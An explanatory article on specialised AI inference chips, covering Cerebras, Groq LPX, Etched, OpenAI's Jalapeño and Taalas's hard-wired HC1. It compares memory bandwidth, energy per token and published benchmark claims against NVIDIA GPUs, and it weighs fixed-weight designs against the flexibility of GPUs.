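Factories make chips on round silicon wafers about 30 cm across and normally cut each wafer into dozens of chips. The equipment can print a pattern of at most 858 square millimetres at a time, which limits the size of a chip. SemiAnalysis describes how Cerebras, another American company, prints 84 identical patterns side by side and connects them instead of cutting them apart. This produces a single processor of 46,225 square millimetres with 900,000 cores. Memory takes up half its area. Most communication between cores stays on the silicon, where it is faster and uses less energy than communication between separate chips.

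In August 2026 Cerebras introduced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers, each with 44 GB of SRAM that it can read at 43,200 TB per second. *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the CS-4 generates more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, and that the rack has a power rating of about 125 to 135 kW.

A large model doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer some of the layers. After a token passes through the first wafer's layers, it moves to the next wafer, and the first starts on a token for another user. Each crossing takes about 2 microseconds on the CS-4, down from 5 on its predecessor. SemiAnalysis expects about 4,000 tokens per second per user on leading models, compared with a realistic 100 for Blackwell GPUs serving a reasonable number of users at once. It also notes that Cerebras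 has 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a GPU but claims to be only up to 30 times as fast. As with LPX, other delays become important once memory is fast enough.

### Why language models outgrew SRAM

Groq's first chip had 230 MB of SRAM, and according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, the company designed it for convolutional neural networks, which mainly process images. That was plenty of memory at the time. The six networks that Google used to evaluate its first TPU had at most 100 million weights each, so any of them would have fitted on one Groq chip at 8 bits per weight. At the same precision, Llama 3.3 70B needs 70 GB, or more than 300 of those chips.

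SRAM can't easily match DRAM's capacity because it takes up much more silicon per bit. It typically uses six transistors to store a bit, whereas DRAM uses one transistor and a capacitor. Logic and memory already fill Cerebras's wafer, Gear Live reports, so adding memory would mean removing cores.

The table shows how many chips it takes just to hold a model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each, or 500 GB.

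| Chip | Main memory | Bandwidth, TB per second | Chips needed for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq LP30 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 | 1,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo (one wafer) | 44 GB SRAM | 43,200 | 12 |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB HBM | 8.6 | 2 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 216 GB HBM | 15.4 | 3 |

Twelve wafers fill four CS-4 racks, which together draw about 500 kW. An operator with enough customers can keep them busy, but one with few customers still has to buy at least that many.

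The KV cache adds to the problem because it grows with every user. A 100,000-token conversation with Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 13 GB, the whole memory of 26 LP30 chips. Ten such conversations would fill an LPX rack, leaving no room for the model. Newer models have smaller caches, but people also use these models for longer tasks. An SRAM system therefore works best with a small or medium-sized model and a few users who will pay for speed.

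### Pairing SRAM chips with GPUs

NVIDIA sells LPX as an addition to racks of its Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. It describes three ways to divide the work. In the simplest, the GPUs do the prefill and send the KV cache to the SRAM chips, which do all the decode.

The second method splits each layer. The GPUs keep the KV cache in their HBM and compute attention, while the SRAM chips hold the feed-forward weights. *Nvidia Inference* (jianyuh, 2026) attributes this split to batching, which makes the feed-forward part much more efficient but barely helps attention. The feed-forward part also keeps no state between tokens.

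Little data has to cross between the racks. If Llama 3.1 8B ran this way, each layer would send 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB at 16 bits, and get the same amount back. The GPU would no longer have to read that layer's 352 MB of feed-forward weights. But the exchange happens in every layer for every token, so it has to be very fast. The GPUs also still read the cache from HBM, which limits the speed of long conversations.

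The third method is speculative decoding. A small draft model quickly proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass over its weights, much as it processes a prompt in prefill. It accepts the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects. Generating several tokens can then require little more memory traffic than generating one. In NVIDIA's arrangement, the SRAM chips run the draft model and the GPUs check its tokens.

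NVIDIA claims that Rubin and LPX together can produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its older GB200 system, for a 2-trillion-weight model at 400 tokens per second per user. A GB200 can serve few users at once at that speed, so the ratio is larger than it would be for slower, cheaper service. The published Gemma benchmark doesn't test the claim, since that model fits in a single LPX rack. LPX entered full production in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as its first announced customer (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*).

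Other companies have made similar arrangements. Cerebras lets customers run prefill on AMD's GPUs. According to 虎嗅网's *GPU帝国松动* (2026), Intel and the chip company SambaNova propose using GPUs for prefill, SambaNova's chips for decode and CPUs for running the tools that AI agents use. All three arrangements use a general-purpose processor for the work that needs the most arithmetic.

### Etched's change of plan

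Etched originally planned a more specialized chip than Groq's or Cerebras's. Its 2024 design, called Sohu, would run only transformers. The steps in a transformer layer always come in much the same order, so Sohu's circuits could follow that order without most of the control logic of a programmable chip. Customers could change the number and size of the layers, but they couldn't run image networks or the recommendation models behind online advertising. Etched wrote that its chips would be "useless" if another architecture replaced transformers.

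Etched justified building a chip only for transformers by counting transistors. It estimated that a multiply-add circuit needs about 10,000 transistors, so the matrix units of NVIDIA's H100 use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion, or about 3%. But many of the other 97% store data and carry it to the arithmetic units, which a transformer chip also has to do, so they aren't all there to provide flexibility.

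The plan also depended on the assumption that requests would have 2,048 tokens of input and only 128 of output. In Etched's example, one step processes a whole new prompt together with the next token for 127 other users. For Llama 3 70B, this step takes 304 trillion operations and reads 212 GB of weights and cache, or about 1,400 operations per byte. An H200 can do 206 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic speed would limit it, and a chip with many more multipliers would be much faster.

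Since then, model outputs have become much longer, and operators reuse the caches of prompts already processed. NVIDIA gives both as reasons why decode now makes up more of the work. Transformers remained dominant, as Etched had predicted, but the balance of their work has shifted from arithmetic towards memory, so a chip with Sohu's emphasis on arithmetic would be less well suited to it.

SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026) reports that Etched later switched to accelerators for a variety of model architectures. Its current systems run Mamba as well as transformers, according to Converge Digest. The original design could not have supported Mamba, which replaces attention with a fixed-size running summary.

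Another way to save energy is to lower the voltage. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) says the arithmetic circuits in its new design run at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. The energy needed to switch a transistor grows roughly with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to about a quarter. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so a chip needs more of them working in parallel to compensate. Etched considers SRAM alone too small, so it adds HBM and lets chips read one another's memory over fast links. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) announced in August that the company had delivered its first rack, to the trading firm Jane Street. Neither announcement includes a measured speed.

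### How Jalapeño works

OpenAI developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the chip a "blank-slate design for modern LLM inference" and said it would work with all language models. It has 216 GB of HBM4 with a bandwidth of 15.4 TB per second, and is rated at 700 W. A Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 system has about half the memory bandwidth and twice the power rating.

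Any core on a GPU can read any part of the memory, but the data passes through several shared levels on the way, which causes long delays. The GPU hides these delays by switching between many pieces of work. When it serves only a few users, it doesn't have enough work to hide them.

Jalapeño has 64 groups of circuits, called core slices, each paired with its own slice of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). On average, a memory slice holds 3.4 GB and delivers 240 GB per second. Software puts each part of the weights and KV cache in the memory slice next to the cores that will use it, so most reads travel a short distance and take a predictable time. The core slices combine partial results over a dedicated network and can keep calculating while they do. A second network handles all other traffic.

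Jalapeño's cores multiply matrices with systolic arrays, but Shan and colleagues report that these can handle smaller matrices than a TPU's can. The arrays therefore waste less capacity on small batches and awkward sizes. The cores also have caches and can reorder instructions, features that Groq deliberately left out. They have to fetch data from memory before they need it, and it is harder to predict whether the data will arrive in time. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* says that OpenAI uses its coding system, Codex, to search for programs that fetch data at the right moment for each matrix size.

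OpenAI uses the same chips for prefill and decode, whereas NVIDIA's pairing with LPX and Cerebras's with AMD split the two phases between different hardware. Shan and colleagues attribute OpenAI's choice to changes in demand during the day. Suppose an operator assigns 50 chips to prefill and 50 to decode, and prefill then grows to 70% of the work. The prefill chips now limit the fleet to 71% of the throughput it would have if every chip could do either task, and more than half of the decode chips are idle. Splitting the phases also requires moving the key-value cache from the prefill chips to the decode chips, which is about 1 GB for an 8,000-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B.

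Shan and colleagues accept that dividing chips into separate groups can be more efficient when demand is large and predictable, and say that NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs benefit from this even when all the chips are the same. But a shared fleet is safer for a company like OpenAI, whose products and models keep changing.

### The August 2026 results

OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It ran three open-weight models on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, and compared the results with those of NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, using the GB200 for GPT-OSS and the newer GB300 for the other two. Throughput counts input and output tokens together, per kilowatt of rated chip power, and latency is the time for a complete request.

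| Model | Peak throughput per kW, Jalapeño and NVIDIA | Latency in seconds, Jalapeño and NVIDIA | Fastest speed for one user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 and 44,960 (1.9×) | 1.03 and 1.80 (1.7×) | 1,459 and 535 (2.7×) |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | 19,641 and 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.65 and 5.99 (3.6×) | 700 and 169 (4.1×) |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | 18,195 and 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.56 and 5.31 (3.4×) | 694 and 182 (3.8×) |

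OpenAI also lists throughput gains of 54 to 104 times, but these compare the systems at the highest speed per user that the NVIDIA system can reach. For DeepSeek R1, that speed is 169 tokens per second, at which a GB300 can serve very few users at once. Jalapeño can reach 700 tokens per second, so at 169 it can still process large batches.

The test used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. About eight in every nine tokens were therefore input, and peak throughput depended heavily on arithmetic. On paper, Jalapeño can do 19 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, and the GB300's chip about 11 trillion. That is a ratio of 1.8, close to the measured gains of 1.7 and 1.5 on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi. At peak throughput, then, the chip's lead is about as large as its rated arithmetic would suggest. (OpenAI tested an early version of the chip, and the rating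 may apply only to a later one.)

For single users, Jalapeño has 1.9 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 chip but ran DeepSeek R1 and Kimi about 4 times as fast. The rest of the speedup must come from shorter delays or from dividing the model among more chips. Even so, Jalapeño ran DeepSeek R1 at only about a tenth of the speed its memory bandwidth would allow. At 4 bits, each token requires reading about 18.5 GB of active weights, so eight Jalapeño chips could generate at most about 6,700 tokens per second.

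Several things limit confidence in the results. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in its laboratory. They had not yet seen results from their preferred test, AgentX, which imitates AI agents with long histories and many exchanges and puts more strain on cache management. Larger, newer models are also harder to run well on a new chip. The power figures cover only the accelerators. Shan and colleagues estimate that a system of 128 Jalapeño chips, including host computers and network switches, draws about 160 kW, or 1,250 W per chip.

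OpenAI's published comparison used speculative decoding on neither side. Shan and colleagues also compared Jalapeño with Blackwell systems that used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model itself drafts the extra tokens. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per watt in almost all cases.

### Jalapeño against Rubin

Rubin is a tougher comparison for Jalapeño than Blackwell is. Like Jalapeño, Rubin has HBM4, and it was already reaching customers in August 2026. OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of that year, with most production in late 2027. Shan and colleagues put Rubin at 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200, comparing the two at similar stages of software development. On that measure, NVIDIA's one-generation gain was much larger than Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell at peak throughput.

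Jalapeño still generated more output tokens per megawatt without speculative decoding than Rubin did with multi-token prediction. The comparison used the best Rubin results available at the time, which NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July.

Shan and colleagues found the two almost equal in output tokens per dollar of total cost of ownership (TCO), which covers hardware, power, cooling and operation over a system's life. They estimate that speculative decoding makes each token 3 to 5 times cheaper, so adding it to Jalapeño could give OpenAI a clear lead. The gain may be smaller for large batches, because checking drafts uses arithmetic capacity and a busy chip has less to spare. Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from OpenAI paying Broadcom a lower profit margin than NVIDIA charges, which would also be true of a less specialised chip.

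The comparison could also change as software improves, since it used early software for both chips. Shan and colleagues think Jalapeño leads because OpenAI got its software working sooner, not because NVIDIA's hardware is inferior. They saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks.

### How much narrowing the gains required

Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño "a generalized inference chip", rejecting press reports that it was made for OpenAI's own models. Two of the three models in the published tests came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. OpenAI had no software for DeepSeek's compressed form of attention until Codex wrote it during preparation for the benchmark. None of the three models was in the original production plan, but the team got all of them running at high performance within two months. To show the chip's flexibility, the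 engineers also ran the video game *Doom* on it.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño with its own future models in mind, and it says the chip's advantage grew in internal tests on its most advanced models. It published no figures for those tests, and it attributes the larger advantage to bigger and more demanding workloads. The chip may therefore be partly fitted to OpenAI's models, but the published gains don't depend on that.

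OpenAI's main sacrifice was support for training. Jalapeño does 4-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, and Tom's Hardware doubts that 4-bit numbers are precise enough for training. The team also had no older software to support, so it could replace the GPU's shared memory system with local slices. The team kept general arithmetic units and enough programmability to run models that did not exist when the design began. Running a new model family well still takes new software, though Codex reduces that work.

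The results suggest that a chip can beat GPUs on energy by specialising in language-model inference as a whole, without being tied to one company's models. They can't show how much more a chip would gain from being built for a single model. Jalapeño still reads every active weight from HBM at each decode step, and those reads use as much energy as they would on a GPU with the same memory.

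## The case for building one model into the chip

Programmable chips read a model's weights again at every decode step, although the weights are the same for every token and every user. Supporters of hard-wired model chips call this wasteful because engineers can build fixed weights into the circuit.

Storing the weights in SRAM, as Groq and Cerebras do, shortens the distance they travel to the arithmetic units, but the chip must still fetch them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, note that reading a weight from SRAM typically takes several times as much energy as the arithmetic done with it. They also argue that a fixed chip can be flexible enough, because one language model can now do many jobs that once needed separate systems, and users can give it new work by changing the prompt.

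Bajic also argues for read-only memory on manufacturing grounds. DRAM is dense, but factories can't make it with the process they use for processors, so designers have to choose between DRAM that is far from the processor and SRAM that takes up more space. Read-only memory avoids this choice because it is compact and needs only ordinary processor transistors and wires.

Knowing a weight in advance also shrinks the circuit needed to multiply by it. To multiply a binary number by 5, a circuit can add the number to four times itself. Multiplying by 4 only shifts the digits two places, which takes wires and no transistors, so the circuit needs only one adder. Liu and colleagues put a multiplier for one fixed 4-bit floating-point weight at 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth of what a general 4-bit multiplier needs.

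### How the HC1 holds Llama 3.1 8B

Taalas has built a working chip on this principle, the HC1, which TSMC makes with its 6-nanometre process. It has 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that the printing equipment allows. The weights sit in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are set by the pattern of a photomask. The KV cache changes with every token, so it goes into SRAM.

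Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and does the multiplication by that weight. Taalas keeps the details secret, but ordinary digital circuits could plausibly do this. A four-bit weight has 16 possible values, so any input has only 16 possible products. A circuit can compute all 16 once and send them along 16 wires past every weight that needs them. Each weight is then a switch connected to one of the wires. In two of the three large matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, every input is multiplied by 14,336 weights, so 16 multiplications would replace 14,336. With 8-bit weights, the circuit would need 256 products and 256 wires, which is much less practical.

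If each weight takes one transistor, the 8 billion weights use about 15% of the HC1's transistors. Storing them in SRAM at 3 bits each, with six transistors per bit, would take 144 billion transistors, almost three times as many as the chip has.

The SRAM can also hold LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a particular use. An adapter leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

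**output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)**

For a matrix *W* of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, *A* might reduce the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and *B* would expand those to 14,336. Together, *A* and *B* have about 295,000 weights, half a percent of the 58.7 million in *W*. The chip can compute *Wx* from its fixed weights and the small correction from *A* and *B*, which are held in SRAM.

### The bandwidth a conventional chip would need

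Taalas reports 17,000 tokens per second for each user, or 59 microseconds per token. To match this speed, a chip that keeps its weights in external memory would have to read all of them in that time. The table compares the bandwidth this would require at different precisions with the 4.8 TB per second of an H200 and the 8 TB per second of a B200.

| Bits per weight | Weights, GB | Bandwidth needed, TB per second | Multiple of an H200 | Multiple of a B200 |
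|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 272 | 57× | 34× |
| 8 | 8 | 136 | 28× | 17× |
| 4 | 4 | 68 | 14× | 8.5× |
| 3 | 3 | 51 | 11× | 6.4× |

Reading 272 TB per second from HBM4, at roughly 3 pJ per bit, would draw about 6.5 kW. With weights stored at 3 bits each, the reads would still draw 1.2 kW. Bajic puts the whole HC1 card's power at about 200 W.

At 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 does about 272 trillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of the H200's 16-bit peak, so its arithmetic is not unusually fast. The H200 could easily generate tokens as fast if it could read its weights from memory quickly enough.

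SRAM systems have enough bandwidth. Two of Groq's LP30 chips can together read 300 TB per second, but they hold only 1 GB, so even a 3-bit copy of the model would need six chips. A single Cerebras wafer can hold the model and read it more than a million times per second. However, heise online lists 1,936 tokens per second for Cerebras on Llama 3.1 8B, 916 for SambaNova and 609 for Groq's older chips, all measured by Artificial Analysis. Bandwidth therefore can't be limiting the Cerebras figure. Some of the HC1's lead over these systems must come from fixed data paths and from fitting everything on one chip, and some may come from how public services share their hardware among customers.

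Because the HC1 reads no weights from outside the chip, it needs only a modest connection to the rest of the computer. If a larger model were spread over several cards, each card would pass its result to the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, that result is 4,096 numbers per token, or about 140 MB per second at full speed, and a standard PCI Express slot carries many times more. The Next Platform describes a 2,500 W server with two ordinary processors and ten HC1 cards.

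### Measurements of the HC1

Taalas ran the benchmark behind its figure of 17,000 tokens per second itself, but it also opened a public chatbot. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second with it. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions and nearly 20,000 on "what is 2+2?". A request for a 100-page book about the meaning of life produced a 14-chapter outline, about 1,000 tokens long, in 0.064 seconds. These speeds come from the demo's own display, not a laboratory measurement, but on typical questions they were only about 6 to 12% below the company's claim.

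Nobody outside Taalas has published a power measurement. If the card draws 200 W, it uses 12 millijoules (mJ) per token. An H200 rated at 700 W uses about 3,000 mJ per token, or 260 times as much, when serving one user at 230 tokens per second. But an H200 serving 206 users at once could in theory produce 13,900 tokens per second in total, at 50 mJ each. The HC1's energy advantage over a fully batched GPU could therefore be as small as fourfold. It would be larger if the HC1 can process several users' tokens at once, since Taalas's figure is for one user.

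### The price of 3-bit weights

Bajic says that number formats below 8 bits had no common standard when Taalas designed the HC1, so the company made its own 3-bit format. The chip combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and he acknowledges "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks". Three bits allow only eight values. If those values are evenly spaced, the gaps between them are about twice as wide as with four bits, so the typical rounding error roughly doubles.

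Taalas's launch statement doesn't give the size of the loss, but *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) offers a rough guide. It tests the same model, the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, in several formats from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The table's average covers five benchmarks, including the three listed separately.

| Version | Average score | Primary-school maths problems (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
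|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 69.5 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 63.5 |
| 3-bit, smallest | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.9 | 59.3 |
| 3-bit, medium | 68.1 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| 3-bit, largest | 68.8 | 74.1 | 79.1 | 62.3 |

The loss is greatest in maths, where a mistake in one step spoils the answer. It also differs among the three 3-bit versions, which shows how much the details of the format matter. These versions store some parts of the model more precisely and keep a separate scale for each small block of weights, so by file size they average between 3.6 and 4.3 bits per weight. The HC1 uses a different format, so its loss could be larger or smaller.

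The small weights also affect the speed comparison. By NVIDIA's figure of 230 tokens per second for the H200, the HC1 is 74 times as fast. If that figure is for 16-bit weights, the GPU could read a 3-bit copy about five times as quickly, which would raise its upper limit from 300 to 1,600 tokens per second. The HC1 is about 11 times as fast as that limit. GPU software rarely gets close to the limit, so the real gap at equal precision is probably between 11 and 74 times. The HC1's rounding is also permanent, while a GPU operator who finds the 3-bit answers too poor can load a more precise version.

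### Two metal layers per model

A stack of metal layers above a chip's transistors connects them. Taalas changes two of these layers for each model, and those two determine both the weights and the route that data takes through the chip.

Engineers were customising chips by changing their wiring long before language models. Wikipedia's *Application-specific integrated circuit* describes the gate arrays in Sinclair's ZX81 and ZX Spectrum home computers of the early 1980s. A gate array is a grid of ready-made logic gates that the manufacturer turns into a particular circuit by changing a metal mask. In the early 2000s, structured ASICs extended this approach to larger ready-made blocks, such as memories. Both were cheaper to design than a fully custom chip and faster than an FPGA.

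A factory can make such wafers up to the last shared layer in advance and finish them when an order arrives. Taalas says it can go from a new set of weights to working cards in two months. The HC1 isn't evidence of that turnaround, because Taalas had to design the shared layers from scratch. It launched the chip in February 2026, and Meta had released Llama 3.1 in mid-2024. The first test of the two-month claim would be a chip for a second model that uses the same shared layers.

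Taalas planned a medium-sized model, trained to reason step by step, for the spring of 2026. A second generation of the chip, HC2, was to follow in the winter, holding about 20 billion weights per chip in a standard 4-bit floating-point format. In August, SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) still gave a measured speed only for the HC1 and described HC2's size as a target. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) notes that the two-month figure still needs to be confirmed in production. The consultancy also doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its present form under AMD, which plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs.

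Taalas has published a chart of the projected performance of a hard-wired DeepSeek R1 against NVIDIA's B200. R1 has 671 billion weights, so at 20 billion per chip it would need 34 chips, close to The Next Platform's guess of 35 cards. Each chip would hold different weights, so each would need its own pair of masks.

### Adding first and multiplying once

Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed a hard-wired system for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model. They laid out the circuits in detail and simulated the system but haven't made a chip.

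They first estimated the size of the obvious design, which has a separate fixed multiplier and adder for each weight. It would need at least 200 transistors per weight, or 24 trillion in total. On a 5-nanometre process, these would cover 176,000 square millimetres, almost four times the area of a Cerebras wafer. The circuit would fill more than 200 of the largest possible chips, each needing its own set of photomasks.

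The model's weights are 4-bit numbers with only 16 possible values. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of up to 2,880 products, so many of the inputs in that sum must share the same weight. The circuit first adds up the inputs that share a weight, then multiplies their total by that weight once.

Take eight inputs and weights that have only three different values:

| Input | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
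|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The usual method multiplies each pair and adds the results:

6 − 5 + 4 + 3.5 − 1 + 8 + 3 − 2 = 16.5

The grouped method adds the inputs that share a weight:

- weight 2: 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18
- weight −1: 5 + 1 + 2 = 8, and 8 × −1 = −8
- weight 0.5: 7 + 6 = 13, and 13 × 0.5 = 6.5

The total is again 16.5, with three multiplications instead of eight. For 2,880 inputs and 16 weight values, the number of multiplications falls from 2,880 to 16.

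Liu and colleagues also simplify the additions. Each input arrives one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest, so adding up a group only requires counting how many of its wires carry a 1 at each step. The inputs with weight 2 are 3, 2 and 4, or 011, 010 and 100 in binary. One of them has a 1 in the lowest place, two have a 1 in the middle place and one has a 1 in the highest place. That gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 9, as before. The calculation takes longer this way, because each input needs several clock cycles to arrive.

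### Putting the weights in the wires

This design encodes each weight in the wiring instead of storing it in a component. Each output has 16 groups of counting circuits, one for each weight value, and a wire connects each input to the group that matches its weight.

The number of inputs in each group differs from one output to the next, but the transistors have to be the same everywhere for the chips to share masks. The team therefore gives each output 106 small counters with 32 inputs each and uses the wiring to assign them to groups. Ninety full counters would be enough for 2,880 inputs. The other 16 allow each group one partly full counter.

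The wires that encode the weights run in four of the upper metal layers, where features are relatively large and the factory can print them with older equipment. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, whose masks cost 5 to 8 times as much, but these layers are identical on all the chips. The system's 16 chips share 60 of their 70 masks and each needs 10 of its own, so the system requires 60 + 160 = 220 masks instead of 1,120. The team estimates the one-time cost of the whole system at $184 million.

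To test the density, Liu and colleagues laid out the circuit for one matrix of 1,024 by 128 weights. It took up 5% less area than the SRAM needed just to store those weights. A version with a separate fixed multiplier for each weight was 14 times as large as the SRAM. The wiring passed the standard checks a factory requires, and the simulated circuit ran at 1 GHz.

### What the 5,555-fold gain compares

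Liu and colleagues report that their 16-chip system would produce 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times as many as one H100. That implies about 45 tokens per second for the H100, which they measured on real hardware with texts of about 2,000 tokens. They say they tuned each system for its best throughput, but they don't give the number of users in the batch.

The baseline is very low even for a single user. GPT-OSS 120B uses about 5 billion weights per token, and the H100 can read 3.35 TB per second from memory. Even with 16-bit weights, the upper limit would be more than 300 tokens per second, and with 4-bit weights it would be about 1,300.

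The simulated system, by contrast, is serving as many users as it can. Each of the model's 36 layers has its own circuits and works in six stages, so 36 × 6 = 216 tokens can be in progress at once, each from a different user. A fair comparison would give the GPU 216 users too. A batch of that size uses nearly every expert, so each step reads all of the model's weights, about 60 GB. The caches add about 17 GB if each user has 2,000 tokens of text. (Half of the model's layers use only the last 128 tokens, which keeps the caches small.) The total of 77 GB just fits in the H100's 80 GB of memory. The GPU can read those 77 GB 43 times per second and produce 216 tokens each time, for an upper limit of about 9,400 tokens per second.

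| Advantage of the simulated system over an H100 | Published | With a fully batched H100 at its upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 5,555× | 27× |
| Tokens per second for each square millimetre of processor | 343× | 1.6× |
| Tokens per joule | 1,047× | 5× |

The second row is so much smaller than the first because the simulated system has 16 large chips and the H100 is a single chip. A real GPU wouldn't reach its upper limit. If it reached half, the hard-wired system would be 10 times as energy-efficient, still a large gain. But that gain also depends on the system performing as well in silicon as in simulation, which is hard to predict for a design that nobody has manufactured.

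The comparison with Cerebras has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues report 85 times the 2,940 tokens per second they measured on Cerebras's public service, but that measurement is probably the speed one customer sees. Their own system's 249,960 tokens per second would be shared among 216 users, so each would get about 1,160. Serving fewer people wouldn't help much, since every token still has to pass through all 216 stages. For a single user, the simulated chip would be slower than the Cerebras service.

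### Proposals further from production

The Immutable Tensor Architecture, a 2025 proposal, uses a chip with fixed weights only for the matrix multiplications and has an ordinary CPU store the KV cache and compute attention. The chip then needs no memory for the conversation, so it can be simpler and cheaper. But the chip and the CPU have to exchange data in every layer. If each round trip took 2 microseconds, Llama 3.1 8B would spend 64 microseconds per token on its 32 exchanges alone, more than the HC1 takes for the entire token. The design therefore suits a laptop or phone better than a system built for speed.

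Proposals for Physical Foundation Models go further and replace digital arithmetic with the physics of an analogue device. In an electrical version, each weight is the conductance of a tiny component, or how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up, so one set of wires can do a whole matrix multiplication with almost no switching. In an optical version, light passing through a fixed structure does the multiplication.

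Analogue devices are noisy, though, and no two components are exactly alike. Engineers can measure the errors in a programmable analogue chip and adjust the weights to compensate, but they can't adjust fixed components. Converting signals between analogue and digital form also takes energy, and Liu and colleagues identify it as a major overhead in existing analogue designs. These ideas are much further from use than the HC1.

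### Where fixed weights stop helping

Hard-wiring removes the need to read weights but doesn't change the KV cache. In the simulated design of Liu and colleagues, the circuits that hold the weights use 77 of each chip's 308 W, so even eliminating their power use would save only a quarter of the chip's power. The on-chip buffer for the cache and the connection to HBM together use 149 W, almost half.

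Long texts make this worse. On the HC1, at least 8 billion of the 53 billion transistors hold weights. If all the others were SRAM, they could store 0.94 GB, enough for about 7,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's cache at 16 bits. The real limit must be lower because the chip also needs transistors for arithmetic. Storing the cache in fewer bits would raise it. The model accepts texts of more than 120,000 tokens. Adapters also take up SRAM. One that adjusts all the feed-forward matrices, with 16 intermediate numbers for each, uses as much as about 430 tokens.

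Liu and colleagues add HBM to each chip for this reason. Their on-chip buffers hold 5.1 GB in total, enough for about 500 tokens for each of 216 users, so even the 2,000-token texts in their comparison would overflow into HBM. With 100,000 tokens per user, the system would have to read 3.7 GB of cache for every token it generates. If each chip's HBM were as fast as an H100's, total output would fall from 250,000 to about 14,500 tokens per second, and memory bandwidth would again be the limit, as it is on a GPU.

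Very large mixture-of-experts models are also a poor fit because they use only a small share of their weights for any one token, about 5% in DeepSeek V3. A GPU keeps the other 95% in DRAM, which stores a bit very cheaply, but on a hard-wired chip they occupy expensive processor silicon. A model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips at the density planned for HC2, whereas two of Google's TPU 8i chips or three Jalapeños can hold it in their HBM. The idle circuits use little power, and with enough users most experts are in use, but an operator has to buy all 50 chips before serving the first user. Liu and colleagues leave extremely large models to future work.

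Manufacturing faults are also harder to work around. Makers of large chips usually include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones. On a hard-wired chip each block holds particular weights, so a spare is useful only if it can take over the weights of whichever block has failed. Liu and colleagues list spare circuits and error correction among the features they still have to add.

The most serious limit is that the main weights can never change. An adapter can adjust a model's tone or specialize it for a narrow task. The HC1 supports adapters, but Liu and colleagues have not yet added them to their design. An adapter with 16 intermediate numbers can shift a layer's 14,336 outputs in only 16 independent directions. It can't add layers, replace the attention mechanism or turn an 8-billion-weight model into a better one. An operator who wants any of those changes needs a new set of chips.

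## The case for staying with GPUs, and how long a model must last to repay its own chip

An operator who buys a GPU pays for more circuits than any one model needs, but the GPU can also run whatever model comes next. Supporters of GPUs consider this flexibility worth more than the efficiency of a narrower chip, because models and their uses change faster than engineers can design hardware. A specialised chip has to repay its development cost before a better model or a better GPU makes it obsolete.

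### How the work changed between 2025 and 2026

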